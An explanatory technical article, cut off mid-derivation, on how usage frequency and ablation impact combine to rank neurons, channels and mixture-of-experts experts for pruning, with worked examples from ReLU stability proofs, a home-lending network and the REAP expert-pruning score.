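# Combining usage frequency and impact measures to identify important components of neural networks

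## Measuring how often a component is used and how much it matters

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a very large number of small adjustable parts. These parts differ widely in how much they contribute to the output, so researchers who want to shrink or understand a network look for ways to rank them. Two common measures are how often the network uses a part and how much the output changes when that part is removed. A component is any part that researchers can score and remove separately, from a single neuron to a whole block of the network. Permanently deleting components from a trained network is called pruning.

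The two measurements often give different results. A component that activates for one input in a thousand seems unimportant when judged by frequency, but it may be the only part of the network that can handle that input.

### Neurons, tokens and experts

A neuron multiplies each number in a list by a stored weight and adds up the results. Neurons that take the same list as input form a layer, and their outputs form the next layer's input. Most networks apply an activation function to each sum before passing it on. The simplest common one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Bau Lab's tutorial *Neuron Interpretation* works through a layer of three neurons that each take the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their weighted sums are 0.67, 1.57 and −3.02, so the layer outputs 0.67, 1.57 and 0, and the third neuron contributes nothing on this input.

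A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a feed-forward layer contains many subnetworks called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*. A small router scores every expert and selects the highest-scoring few (six or eight in the models they tested). It then converts those scores into gate weights that add up to one. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight.

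### Counting uses

Usage frequency is the share of inputs or tokens on which a component is active or selected. For a neuron, *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) defines it as the fraction of inputs on which the activation is above zero. For an expert, it is the share of tokens that the router sends to it. Both counts are exact because a ReLU neuron at zero and an unselected expert contribute nothing to later computation.

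Counting how often a component is used requires a sample of inputs, known as calibration data, so the result depends on both the network and the sample. A neuron that stays at zero for the whole sample may be permanently stuck there, or the sample may contain no input from the region where the neuron responds. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) lists the second possibility among the causes of inactivity.

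Most current language models use activation functions other than ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design is SwiGLU, whose activation function, SiLU, approaches zero smoothly. For an input of −4, ReLU outputs exactly 0, while SiLU outputs about −0.07. Almost every neuron in a SwiGLU model is therefore slightly active on almost every token, so measuring usage frequency requires choosing a cutoff for what counts as active.

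One choice is a fixed threshold. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) describes a method that uses about 20,000 tokens of text to set a threshold for each weight matrix, then treats every activation below it as zero. This removes 40–50% of activations with little loss of accuracy. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a relative rule that keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total, and zeroes the rest. If p is 0.9 and a layer has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rule keeps the first three, so the neuron at 1 counts as unused. In a layer with activations of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the neuron at 1 counts as used. Two researchers who use different rules can therefore correctly report different frequencies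 for the same network and text.

Even a cutoff at zero is uninformative for some components. Neurons inside attention layers have no activation function to remove negative values, and most of them take values spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero. Such a neuron is above zero about half the time whatever its role, and Pochinkov and Schoots dropped the frequency measure for these neurons. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) instead builds impact into the definition of use, counting neurons as "activated" if they have a relatively large effect on their layer's output. That definition suits the paper's purpose of choosing training data, but a frequency counted this way is not independent of impact.

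### Measuring impact by ablation

Impact, also called materiality, is the change in a network's output or loss caused by removing a component. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and the network is trained to lower it. Researchers measure impact by ablation, which means running the network with the component's output replaced by some other value.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this for every channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier. (A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image.) For each image, they averaged a channel's effect on accuracy and its effect on loss, each as a share of the network's total. Impact was spread across many images. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most strongly, 0.2% of the test set, accounted for about 1.5% of its impact, and the top half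 of the images accounted for about 77%. Counting a channel as used only on that top half would therefore miss more than a fifth of its impact.

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's value on some other input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that resample ablation averages the effects of many such replacements, whereas mean ablation averages the activations first. Zero ablation is the easiest to apply, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that zero has no special meaning for an activation. For example, if a component's output is always close to 3, zero ablation gives later layers a value they do not normally receive.

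*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. A component that outputs the same value on every input therefore has no measured impact under mean ablation, although deleting it outright would shift every later computation.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the values that replace the original activations. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with resampled values, depending on where those values came from. Which method does the least damage also varies. *On the importance of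 single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation was significantly less damaging than mean ablation in small image classifiers.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the variation by separating two sources of damage: losing the information that the component carried about the input, and inserting misleading information through the replacement value, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which it must supply the right name. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. So most of the damage that zero ablation recorded for a typical component had little to do with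 the information the component carried. This is a serious distortion when the goal is to understand the network. It matters less for pruning, because deleting a component usually does leave a zero in its place, and the pruned network suffers both kinds of damage unless it is repaired.

### Cheaper estimates

Ablating components one by one requires a separate run of the network for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that would need testing on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers who need to score every component therefore use estimates.

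The simplest measure of impact is the size (the norm) of the vector that a component adds to its layer's output. For experts, Liu and colleagues multiply this norm by the gate weight and add up the products over the tokens sent to the expert; a score called REAP averages the same product over those tokens. This estimate doesn't account for the router sending tokens to replacement experts after a removal, or for the resulting changes in gate weights. Liu and colleagues also computed the damage to the layer's output with this rerouting included. The two rankings mostly agreed on at least 95% of the experts to remove, and on about 85% in the worst case. But both are measured at the layer's own output, where a norm can't show whether later layers will barely respond to a large vector or whether a small one may change a close decision.

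The gradient accounts for how later layers affect the loss. It measures the rate at which the loss changes as an activation changes, so multiplying it by the size of an intended change estimates the effect of that change. Zero ablation removes the whole activation, so the estimate is minus the gradient times the activation. Scoring every component on a prompt takes only two ordinary runs of the network and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once. The estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient is the slope at one point, and removing a component moves the activation far from that point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example where removing an input changes the output by 0.993, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.034. The estimate is about thirty times too small because the function has flattened out there, an effect called saturation.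 Kramár and colleagues identify a second failure, called cancellation. A component may affect the output through two routes with opposite signs, and a small error in one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the error in gradient estimates varies a great deal with the model and the task. The study compared estimates with true effects for the five most important components in each of fourteen pairings of model and task. Average errors ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate, and a correction for curvature moved it up to 12th. Such estimates can produce a shortlist of components to test directly, but they are weaker grounds for deleting components, because nobody would go on to test the ones they underrate.

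### Frequency times conditional impact

Usage frequency and impact fit together through a short piece of arithmetic. Take N inputs, and suppose the network uses a component on n of them. For each input, let d be the rise in loss that follows from removing the component. The average damage is the sum of all the d values divided by N. If removal changes nothing on the inputs where the component is unused, those inputs add zero to the sum, which leaves

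average damage = (sum of d over the n used inputs) ÷ N = (n ÷ N) × (sum of d over the n used inputs) ÷ n.

The factor n ÷ N is the usage frequency. The rest is the conditional impact, the average damage on just those inputs where the network uses the component. Their product is the total contribution:

total contribution = usage frequency × conditional impact.

The damage formula of Liu and colleagues has this structure because it adds up changes in the layer's output over only the tokens that the router sent to the expert.

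The identity depends on the condition that removing a component changes nothing on inputs that don't use it. Zero ablation of a ReLU neuron meets this condition exactly, because it replaces a zero with a zero on those inputs. Mean ablation does not. If a neuron outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 2, so mean ablation replaces the zeros with 2s. For smooth activations, the condition holds only approximately, because activations below the cutoff still have some effect. In language models, attention carries information from one token to later ones, so removing an expert that processed the third token can change the prediction at the tenth, even if the tenth token never went to that expert. For the loss, the identity is therefore reliable only if each whole text counts as one input and an expert counts as used when any token in the text goes to it.

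The identity also applies to only one component at a time. If two components can substitute for each other, removing either one may have no impact while removing both severely damages the network, so total contributions do not add up to the damage from deleting a group. Positive and negative impacts also cancel in the average. A component that lowers the loss on some inputs and raises it equally on others has a total contribution of zero, which is why Kramár and colleagues average absolute values.

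### Four components compared

Consider four components measured separately on the same 1,000 inputs.

| Component | Inputs on which it is used | Usage frequency | Conditional impact | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 5 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| C | 500 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Ranking by frequency alone makes B and D equally good candidates for deletion, although deleting B does a hundred times as much harm. Total contribution separates B from D but ties A with B. In a language model, whose loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, a rise of 0.01 leaves that probability at 99% of its former value, and a rise of 1.0 leaves it at 37%. Deleting A would therefore do slight harm to half of all inputs, which few users would notice, while deleting B would concentrate the same total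 harm on five inputs and probably ruin the predictions for them. Conditional impact separates A from B but ties A with D, whose total contribution is a hundred times smaller.

A two-by-two classification keeps the four apart. The cutoffs below, 10% for frequency and 0.001 for total contribution, are arbitrary.

| | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| High total contribution | A | B |
| Low total contribution | C | D |

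If the vertical axis showed conditional impact with a cutoff of 0.1, A would move down into the same cell as C, and only B would be in the upper row. B is a specialist component, meaning that it is rarely used but has high conditional impact.

If B's inputs become ten times as common, making up 50 of every 1,000, and the use of the other components stays the same, B's frequency rises to 5% and its total contribution to 0.05, ten times that of A. B's conditional impact is still 1.0, and no weight in the network has changed. B was tied with A and now ranks clearly above it, only because the calibration data changed. A small sample can instead make B look less important than it is. A random sample of 100 inputs from the original mix would miss B's inputs altogether about 60% of the time. B's measured frequency would then be zero, and its conditional impact could not be computed.

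In real networks too, the components used most often are not always the ones with the most impact. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares frequency and impact for features, which are directions in a model's activations found by a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active on few inputs. For three of the four kinds of autoencoder examined, rarely active features were more likely to affect the output, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.10, but for the fourth the correlation was +0.74. The paper attributes this exception to the fourth autoencoder's design, which ties how often a feature is active to how strongly it is active, and stronger activation raises the gradient estimate used to measure the feature's effect.

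Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide more indirect evidence. For each example of a task, they listed the 10% of components with the highest estimated impact, then ablated the components that recurred in at least half of the lists. Because removing any large set does some harm, they also ablated a random set of the same size and type as a control. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks recurred often, but on a Boolean logic task, removing the recurring ones did little more damage than removing the random set. Recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical list, but across the tasks, removing them generally did more damage relative to the control than removing the recurring heads and blocks did. This is not a direct test of usage frequency, because Li and Subramani counted high impact scores rather than activations, but it does show that a component can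 recur across examples without being needed.

### Why people prune, and which errors they can accept

One reason to prune a network is to save memory. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts per token but has to store them all, and Liu and colleagues call memory the major bottleneck in deploying such models. If A and B are the same size, they take up the same amount of memory, however rarely the network uses B. But deletion is permanent, so it affects every future input that needs the deleted component. Someone who runs a model for one narrow task can accept losing components that specialize in other tasks, but someone who offers a general model cannot. Average scores may not reveal the damage. Szatkowski and colleagues, for example, look for the largest share of activations that can be set to zero while keeping at least 99% of performance. If losing B turned five right answers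 in a thousand into wrong ones, accuracy would fall by half a percentage point, and a model that started near 100% accuracy would still meet that criterion.

To make a model faster, a program can skip a component on inputs that don't use it and keep it for those that do. In the ideal case, skipping half of the activations halves the time spent multiplying by weights, according to *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices*. A program can therefore save time by skipping a rarely used component such as B, without anyone deleting it. A wrong decision to skip affects the text being processed, and an engineer can tighten the cutoff for skipping afterwards. Mixture-of-experts models already skip experts in this way, so removing some of them barely changes the computation per token if the router still selects the same number.

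Other researchers prune a network to make it easier to explain. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) cites evidence that pruned networks can predict as well as the originals and be easier to interpret. A small uniform loss of accuracy hardly matters for this purpose, so these researchers might remove A along with C and D. But if they also removed B, the explanation would be wrong about the five inputs that the network handles by a separate route, and those inputs may need explaining most.

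## Silent and rarely active parts of ReLU networks

If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input the network could receive, removing it doesn't change the network's output. Usage frequency alone is then enough to justify deleting the neuron, without measuring its impact. Testing a sample of inputs can't prove that a neuron is always silent, because an untested input might activate it. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proved it mathematically for neurons in small image classifiers. They call the result exact compression because the smaller network gives the same output as the original on every allowed input.

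### Proving that a neuron never activates

The sum that a neuron passes to its ReLU usually includes a constant called the bias. Serra and colleagues call the neuron stably inactive if this sum is zero or negative for every allowed input, and stably active if it is zero or positive for every such input. These definitions require specifying the allowed inputs in advance. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Serra and colleagues allow every image whose 784 pixel values lie between 0 and 1, including images that look nothing like a digit.

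In the first layer, the check is simple arithmetic. A neuron that adds two inputs between 0 and 1 and has a bias of −3 can never get above −1 before the ReLU. Deeper layers are harder to check because their inputs depend on one another. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), with a and b between 0 and 1, and a second-layer neuron adds their outputs with a bias of −1.5. The two first-layer neurons are never active together, so the second-layer neuron can reach at most −0.5 before its ReLU and is stably inactive. A check that treated the two outputs as independent would miss this, because each output can reach 1, which would give a maximum of 0.5.

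Mixed-integer programming can take such dependencies into account. It finds the largest or smallest value of some quantity under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Let y be a neuron's sum. The program writes y = h − s, where h is the neuron's output and s is the amount by which the sum falls below zero. It then adds a switch z, which must be 0 or 1:

0 ≤ h ≤ M × z and 0 ≤ s ≤ m × (1 − z).

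The constants M and m are upper bounds on h and s, respectively. If z is 1, s must be zero and the neuron outputs its sum. If z is 0, the output h must be zero. A solver applies these constraints to all the earlier layers and searches the allowed inputs for the largest sum that a chosen neuron can reach. If that maximum is zero or less, the neuron is stably inactive.

Earlier methods solved a separate problem of this kind for each neuron, which was slow. Serra and colleagues used the fact that stability is much easier to disprove than to prove, because one input that activates the neuron and one that doesn't are enough to disprove it. They first run the training images through the network, which rules out most neurons within seconds. The solver then looks for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet observed for them, removes those neurons, and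 repeats the search. Once it proves that no allowed input can produce a new state, every remaining neuron is stable. The median speedup over the earlier method was 83-fold on MNIST and 183-fold on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

### Folding away neurons that are always active

A stably active neuron has a usage frequency of 100%, and setting its output to zero could change every prediction, but it may still be possible to remove the neuron without any loss. Because the ReLU never cuts off its sum, the neuron is a linear function of its inputs, and other neurons may already supply the same information. Take three neurons that compute a + 1, b + 2 and a + b + 5, where a and b are again between 0 and 1. The third output always equals the sum of the first two plus 2. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the third output by 4, it can instead add 4 to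 its weights on the first two outputs and 8 to its bias, which makes the third neuron unnecessary. When every neuron in a layer is stable, the whole layer is linear and can be removed by multiplying its weights into those of the next layer.

How much of a network this removes depends on how it was trained. Serra and colleagues could remove almost nothing from ordinarily trained classifiers. To remove more, they had to train with ℓ1 regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which makes more neurons stable. For MNIST, they report removing about 20% of neurons and 40% of connections without losing accuracy. The detailed results in the supplement to *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* are slightly less favorable. For example, a network with two layers of 100 neurons that matched the 97.9% accuracy reached without the penalty lost 18% of its neurons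 and 31% of its connections. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same size lost 31% of its neurons and 56% of its connections, with an accuracy of 53.6% against 54.3% without the penalty. The compression is exact, so any loss of accuracy comes from the penalty during training.

Exact compression also finds unneeded connections that magnitude pruning would keep. Magnitude pruning, a cruder but very common method, deletes the connections with the smallest weights. The connections of stably inactive neurons never affect the output, but some had such large weights that magnitude pruning would have reached them only after deleting 99% of the network.

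The main limitation is scale. The largest classifiers tested had 1,600 hidden neurons, and some runs on networks with five layers of 100 neurons hit the three-hour time limit. This proof is infeasible for large language models. Most current ones also use smooth activation functions, which produce few exact zeros, so there would be little to prove.

### When a neuron is silent only on a sample

Serra and colleagues also tried treating a neuron as stable, without proof, if it never changed state on the training images. This rule marked 32% of neurons as stable in the MNIST classifiers, 41% for CIFAR-10 and 42% for CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. About 1% of the marked neurons were not stable on the test images. A similar share were wrongly marked in a small convolutional network, where removing them had no net effect on accuracy.

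So silence on a large sample is good evidence that a neuron will rarely activate on further inputs from the same source. If a neuron is silent on N randomly drawn inputs, its activation frequency is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 0.006% for 50,000 images. This limit is slightly optimistic when the sample is training images, since the network was fitted to them. It also doesn't measure how much damage removing the neuron would do on the rare input where the neuron matters, and it doesn't hold if later inputs come from a different source.

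The proof, by contrast, also covers images of random noise that no user will ever send, so a neuron that only noise could activate has to be kept. One compromise is to narrow the set of allowed inputs. Serra and colleagues tried this by limiting the total brightness of an MNIST image to the range found in the data, which cut the average running time by about 18%.

### Does low activity predict low damage?

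Most pruning methods require only that a neuron is rarely active. Hu and colleagues (2016) ranked components by their average percentage of zeros, which is 100% minus the usage frequency. *Pruning sparse features for cognitive modeling* (Truong and Hasson, 2024) reports that pruning guided by this ranking maintained or improved classification accuracy.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested more carefully whether such statistics predict damage. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts per setting. They reduced the output of each ReLU neuron to "on" or "off" and computed three scores. One was entropy, which measures how unpredictable the state is. For an on/off neuron, entropy depends only on the usage frequency f:

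entropy = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

A neuron that is active for half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. A neuron active for 0.5% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.045 bits, and so does one active for 99.5%, so neurons that are almost always active rank as just as dispensable under this score as neurons that are almost always silent.

The other two scores also use the image's class. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's state reduces uncertainty about the class. Kullback–Leibler selectivity measures the difference between the neuron's average behavior and its behavior on the class where that difference is largest. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a neuron is on for every image of one class and for no other images. Its entropy and mutual information are both 0.47 bits, but its selectivity is 3.3 bits. A neuron that switches on at random for half of all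 images scores zero on mutual information and selectivity, but entropy alone would rank it above the useful neuron because its entropy is 1 bit.

Amjad and colleagues then set neurons to zero one after another, in order of each score, and compared the test error with the error from zeroing neurons in random order. They removed neurons cumulatively because these networks were so redundant that removing a single neuron often had a negligible effect.

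When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the lowest entropy or mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random, and much more in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. This happened because first-layer neurons had lower scores than second-layer neurons, so they were removed first, even though the rest of the network depended on them. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing low-scoring neurons generally did less damage than removing random ones, although the effect was weaker for entropy than for the two scores that use the class. This reconciles the results with *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, which had found class selectivity to be a poor guide to importance. The link between low scores and low damage was also weak in networks with sigmoid activations,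 which are never exactly zero, and in those with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values during training.

Activity identified important neurons most clearly in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active to any useful degree. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing the other 180 or so had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, the 100 highest-scoring neurons were enough for full performance, yet about 250 had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify. The scores could therefore be used to find neurons that contributed nothing, but not to determine which active neurons were redundant.

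They can also miss neurons that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each have zero mutual information with the class, even though the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on.

### Removable units and redundant units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of units, meaning neurons or convolutional channels, that a network can do without. Removing a prunable unit changes the output little. A redundant unit's activations are a linear combination of those of other units in its layer, so adjusting the weights of the other units can compensate for its removal.

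A unit can be prunable without being redundant, and vice versa. Suppose a unit varies independently of all the others in its layer, but its outgoing weights are zero. It is prunable but not redundant, and it may be active on every input. Now suppose two units always have the same activation u, and the output should be 2u. Their outgoing weights could be 51 and −49, which add up to 2. Either unit is redundant, but removing one without adjusting the other changes the output to 51u or −49u. Ablation would therefore show a very high impact for both units, even though the network needs only one of them. Usage frequency would not reveal the problem either, since both units are active on the same inputs.

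To see how common prunable and redundant units are, Casper and colleagues trained networks at a quarter to four times their normal width. They measured prunability by removing random units until 20% of the predicted labels had changed, a generous tolerance. They measured redundancy by taking the number of units in a layer and subtracting the number of independent directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in its activations. In two kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. In most of the other experiments, doubling the width more than doubled both numbers.

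In networks that differed only in the size of their random starting weights, small weights led to more prunable units and larger ones to more redundant units. So a pruning method that works on one network may not work on another with the same architecture and data. The experiment shows that wide networks have many more units than they need, and that low activity is only one of several possible reasons, along with small outgoing weights. It doesn't test whether low activity would have identified the removable units, because units were removed at random.

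Truong and Hasson also used activity to choose what to remove, but they judged the damage differently. They wanted to preserve which images a network treats as similar, because cognitive scientists compare such similarities with human judgments. They measured similarity by correlating the last hidden layer's activations for every pair of 5,000 training images. Then, one layer at a time, they removed components, starting with the least often active, until removing more would have pushed the squared correlation between the new and original similarities below 0.8. They repeated this for 50 random initializations of LeNet5, a small convolutional network.

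The procedure compressed the CIFAR-10 networks about threefold and the MNIST networks about 74-fold, though the MNIST figure varied widely between runs. Compression was much the same whether pruning ran from the first layer to the last or in reverse, but the two orders removed quite different components from the last hidden layer. A component's activity depends on what remains in the layers before it, so a ranking made on the intact network becomes outdated as pruning proceeds. Classification accuracy recovered after further training, which implies that pruning alone had reduced it.

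This test is not very sensitive to the loss of specialist components. A component that is active on 25 of the 5,000 images can affect only about 1% of the image pairs, so the overall correlation would barely change even if the network could no longer tell those 25 images apart. Truong and Hasson also don't compare their ranking with a random order, so it is unclear how much of the compression came from ranking by activity and how much from the networks being larger than necessary.

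### Counting regions in a home-lending model

A bank that uses a neural network to assess loans must be able to explain its decisions, and a smaller model is easier to explain. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, by researchers at Wells Fargo and two universities, describes simplifying such a network by counting how often it uses a different kind of component.

For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. The list of these states is the activation pattern, and all inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Within a region, the off neurons contribute zero and the on neurons pass on their sums unchanged, so the network reduces to one linear formula. One example is a network with a single input x and two neurons, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2 − x), whose output is three times the first plus the second.

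| Region | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x below 1 | second | 2 − x |
| x between 1 and 2 | both | 2x − 1 |
| x above 2 | first | 3x − 3 |

The three formulas describe the network exactly. When the network has more inputs, each region is a block of the input space with flat sides. A region's usage frequency is the share of the data that falls inside it.

Large networks can have almost as many regions as training examples. On a public credit dataset, a network with four layers of 40 neurons divided roughly 7,900 training cases among 7,423 regions. The home-lending network had only two layers of five neurons and used 55 facts about each loan to predict default. Its training data fell into 62 regions, 14 of which contained a single loan or only loans with the same outcome.

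For each region, the researchers counted the loans and calculated the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculated each formula's AUC on the loans inside its region (local AUC) and on all training loans (global AUC). The largest region held 2,303 loans, with a local AUC of 0.791. Another held 155 loans, of which 94% had defaulted. Its formula had a local AUC of only 0.579 but a global AUC of 0.823, so it contains little that is specific to its region. Both AUCs measure how good a formula is, but they don't measure what changes when another formula replaces it.

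The researchers used a clustering algorithm to merge neighboring regions with similar formulas. Any cluster that was still too small (they suggest a threshold of about 30 cases) joined its nearest large neighbor, regardless of its formula. They then replaced the original formulas by fitting a new linear model to each cluster. This reduced the 62 regions to three, containing 5,602, 747 and 219 loans.

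Merging doesn't shrink the network, which still has to assign each loan to a region. To shrink it, the researchers used flattening, which replaces the network with a new one that has a single hidden layer, here of three neurons. They gave each neuron the formula of one merged region, fitted the output weights and trained the new network a little further.

| | Original network | Merged regions | Flattened network |
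|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 62 regions | 3 regions | 3 neurons |
| Training AUC | 0.8476 | 0.8532 | 0.8538 |
| Test AUC | 0.8316 | 0.8388 | 0.8368 |

Simplification appears to have improved the predictions slightly, but the paper elsewhere gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would turn the gain into a small loss. With either figure, three linear models did about as well as 62. On the public credit data, merging usually left just one or two regions and raised the average test AUC from 0.800 to 0.805. But on an artificial task of telling apart two concentric circles, it lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872, because a few straight lines approximate a circle poorly.

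In *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, Knauth (2020) flattened a larger network for the same lending data without merging first. The network's 30 neurons produced 202 regions, which became a single layer of 201 neurons. Knauth then repeatedly deleted the neuron with the smallest output weight and refitted the output layer. Deleting many neurons at once is riskier, because several may each add a slight bend in the same direction and together form a curve. Any one of them can be deleted with little effect, but deleting the whole group would remove the curve.

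### What merging could hide

The paper on merging reports AUC for the whole test set and describes the three final regions. It doesn't report results for the borrowers whose small regions disappeared, and a serious failure among them might barely change the overall AUC. If the test set is about as large as the training set, a region with 20 test loans, half of them defaults, is involved in roughly 0.6% of the comparisons that make up the AUC. If merging reversed all of those comparisons from right to wrong, the AUC would fall by about 0.006, less than the reported gain of 0.007.

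There is good reason to distrust the formulas of very small regions, since one loan provides almost no evidence of how 55 variables affect default. The researchers regard such regions as a product of networks with too many parameters. But a small region may also contain an unusual kind of borrower for whom the usual relationships don't hold. The number of loans can't distinguish these cases, so a rule based on size merges both kinds of region.

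The counts also depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Only about 1% of the loans had defaulted, so they discarded most of the others to make the two groups equal. A region with ten non-defaulters in the balanced sample therefore represents roughly a thousand borrowers in the original data, but a threshold of 30 treats it the same as a region with ten defaulters, which represents about ten.

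A more direct check would compare each borrower's predicted risk before and after merging and report the largest changes for each of the original 62 regions. For regions with very few loans, the lender would need to collect more cases of the same kind to judge whether the original formula or its replacement was more accurate. Some new borrowers will also fall into regions that contained no training loans. The merging method assigns them to the nearest known regions, so their explanations come from a model fitted only to borrowers in other regions.

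## Pruning experts by use or by output in REAP

The router in a mixture-of-experts model divides tokens among experts, much as activation patterns divide loans among regions. Deleting the experts that receive the fewest tokens therefore carries the same risk as merging the smallest regions, because some of those experts may be specialists.

The main reason to delete experts is to save memory. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model, has 160 experts in each layer, and its router selects 8 of them per token. Only about 35 billion of its 480 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) are used to process one token. But the router selects again for every token in every layer, and its selections can't be predicted. If they were random and even, one token would use 5% of a layer's experts, and a passage of 100 tokens would use more than 99% of them. All the experts therefore have to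 stay in fast memory, or the computer would keep stopping to fetch them from slower storage. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 480 gigabytes.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes the usual way to shrink such a model, which is to delete the lowest-scoring experts in every layer along with their router weights. The router still selects the same number of experts per token, but only from those that remain.

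### Three scores

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared three ways of choosing which experts to delete. Let n be the number of calibration tokens that the router sends to an expert, f the expert's output for one of those tokens, ‖f‖ the norm of that output, and g the gate weight. The scores are:

Frequency = n

EAN (expert activation norm) = sum of ‖f‖ over the n tokens

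REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) = (sum of g × ‖f‖ over the n tokens) ÷ n

EAN equals n times the average output norm, so it estimates total contribution but ignores the gate weight. REAP estimates conditional impact, because dividing by n removes the effect of frequency. The three measures can rank experts completely differently, as in this invented example of three experts, where each expert's output norm and gate weight are constant across the tokens it receives.

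| Expert | Frequency | Output norm | Gate weight | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 6,000 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| R | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 9 |

If one expert has to go, Frequency selects R, EAN selects Q and REAP selects P.

Researchers have used the name "EAN" for different formulas, so results for it need some care. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the score in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*. Their printed formula appears to take the norm of each output coordinate over all tokens and then add up those norms. That version would grow with the square root of n, so frequency would count for less than in the sum that Lasby and colleagues use.

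### The argument for REAP

Lasby and colleagues derive their score from what happens to one token when its expert disappears. Suppose the router had selected expert j, with gate weight g_j. After the deletion, the router promotes the best expert that it had previously passed over, i, and gives it a gate weight g_i. The gate weights of the other selected experts also change, so that the total is again one. The change in the layer's output therefore has two parts. The substitution error is the difference between what j contributed and what i contributes instead:

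substitution error = g_j × f_j − g_i × f_i.

The renormalization error comes from the new weights on the other experts. Lasby and colleagues treat it as the smaller part, because the new weights change the size of those experts' outputs but not their direction.

Suppose the router selects two experts for a token, and each expert outputs a single number. Expert j has a gate weight of 0.4 and an output of 5, and the other expert has a gate weight of 0.6 and an output of 10, so the layer outputs 2 + 6 = 8. After j is pruned, the router replaces it with an expert that has a gate weight of 0.25 and an output of −4, and the other expert's weight rises to 0.75. The layer now outputs −1 + 7.5 = 6.5, a change of 1.5. The substitution error is 2 − (−1) = 3, but the other expert's higher weight adds 1.5 to the output, which offsets half of that error.

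The router ranked i below j, so g_i should be no larger than g_j. This gives an upper limit on the substitution error:

‖g_j × f_j − g_i × f_i‖ ≤ g_j × (‖f_j‖ + ‖f_i‖).

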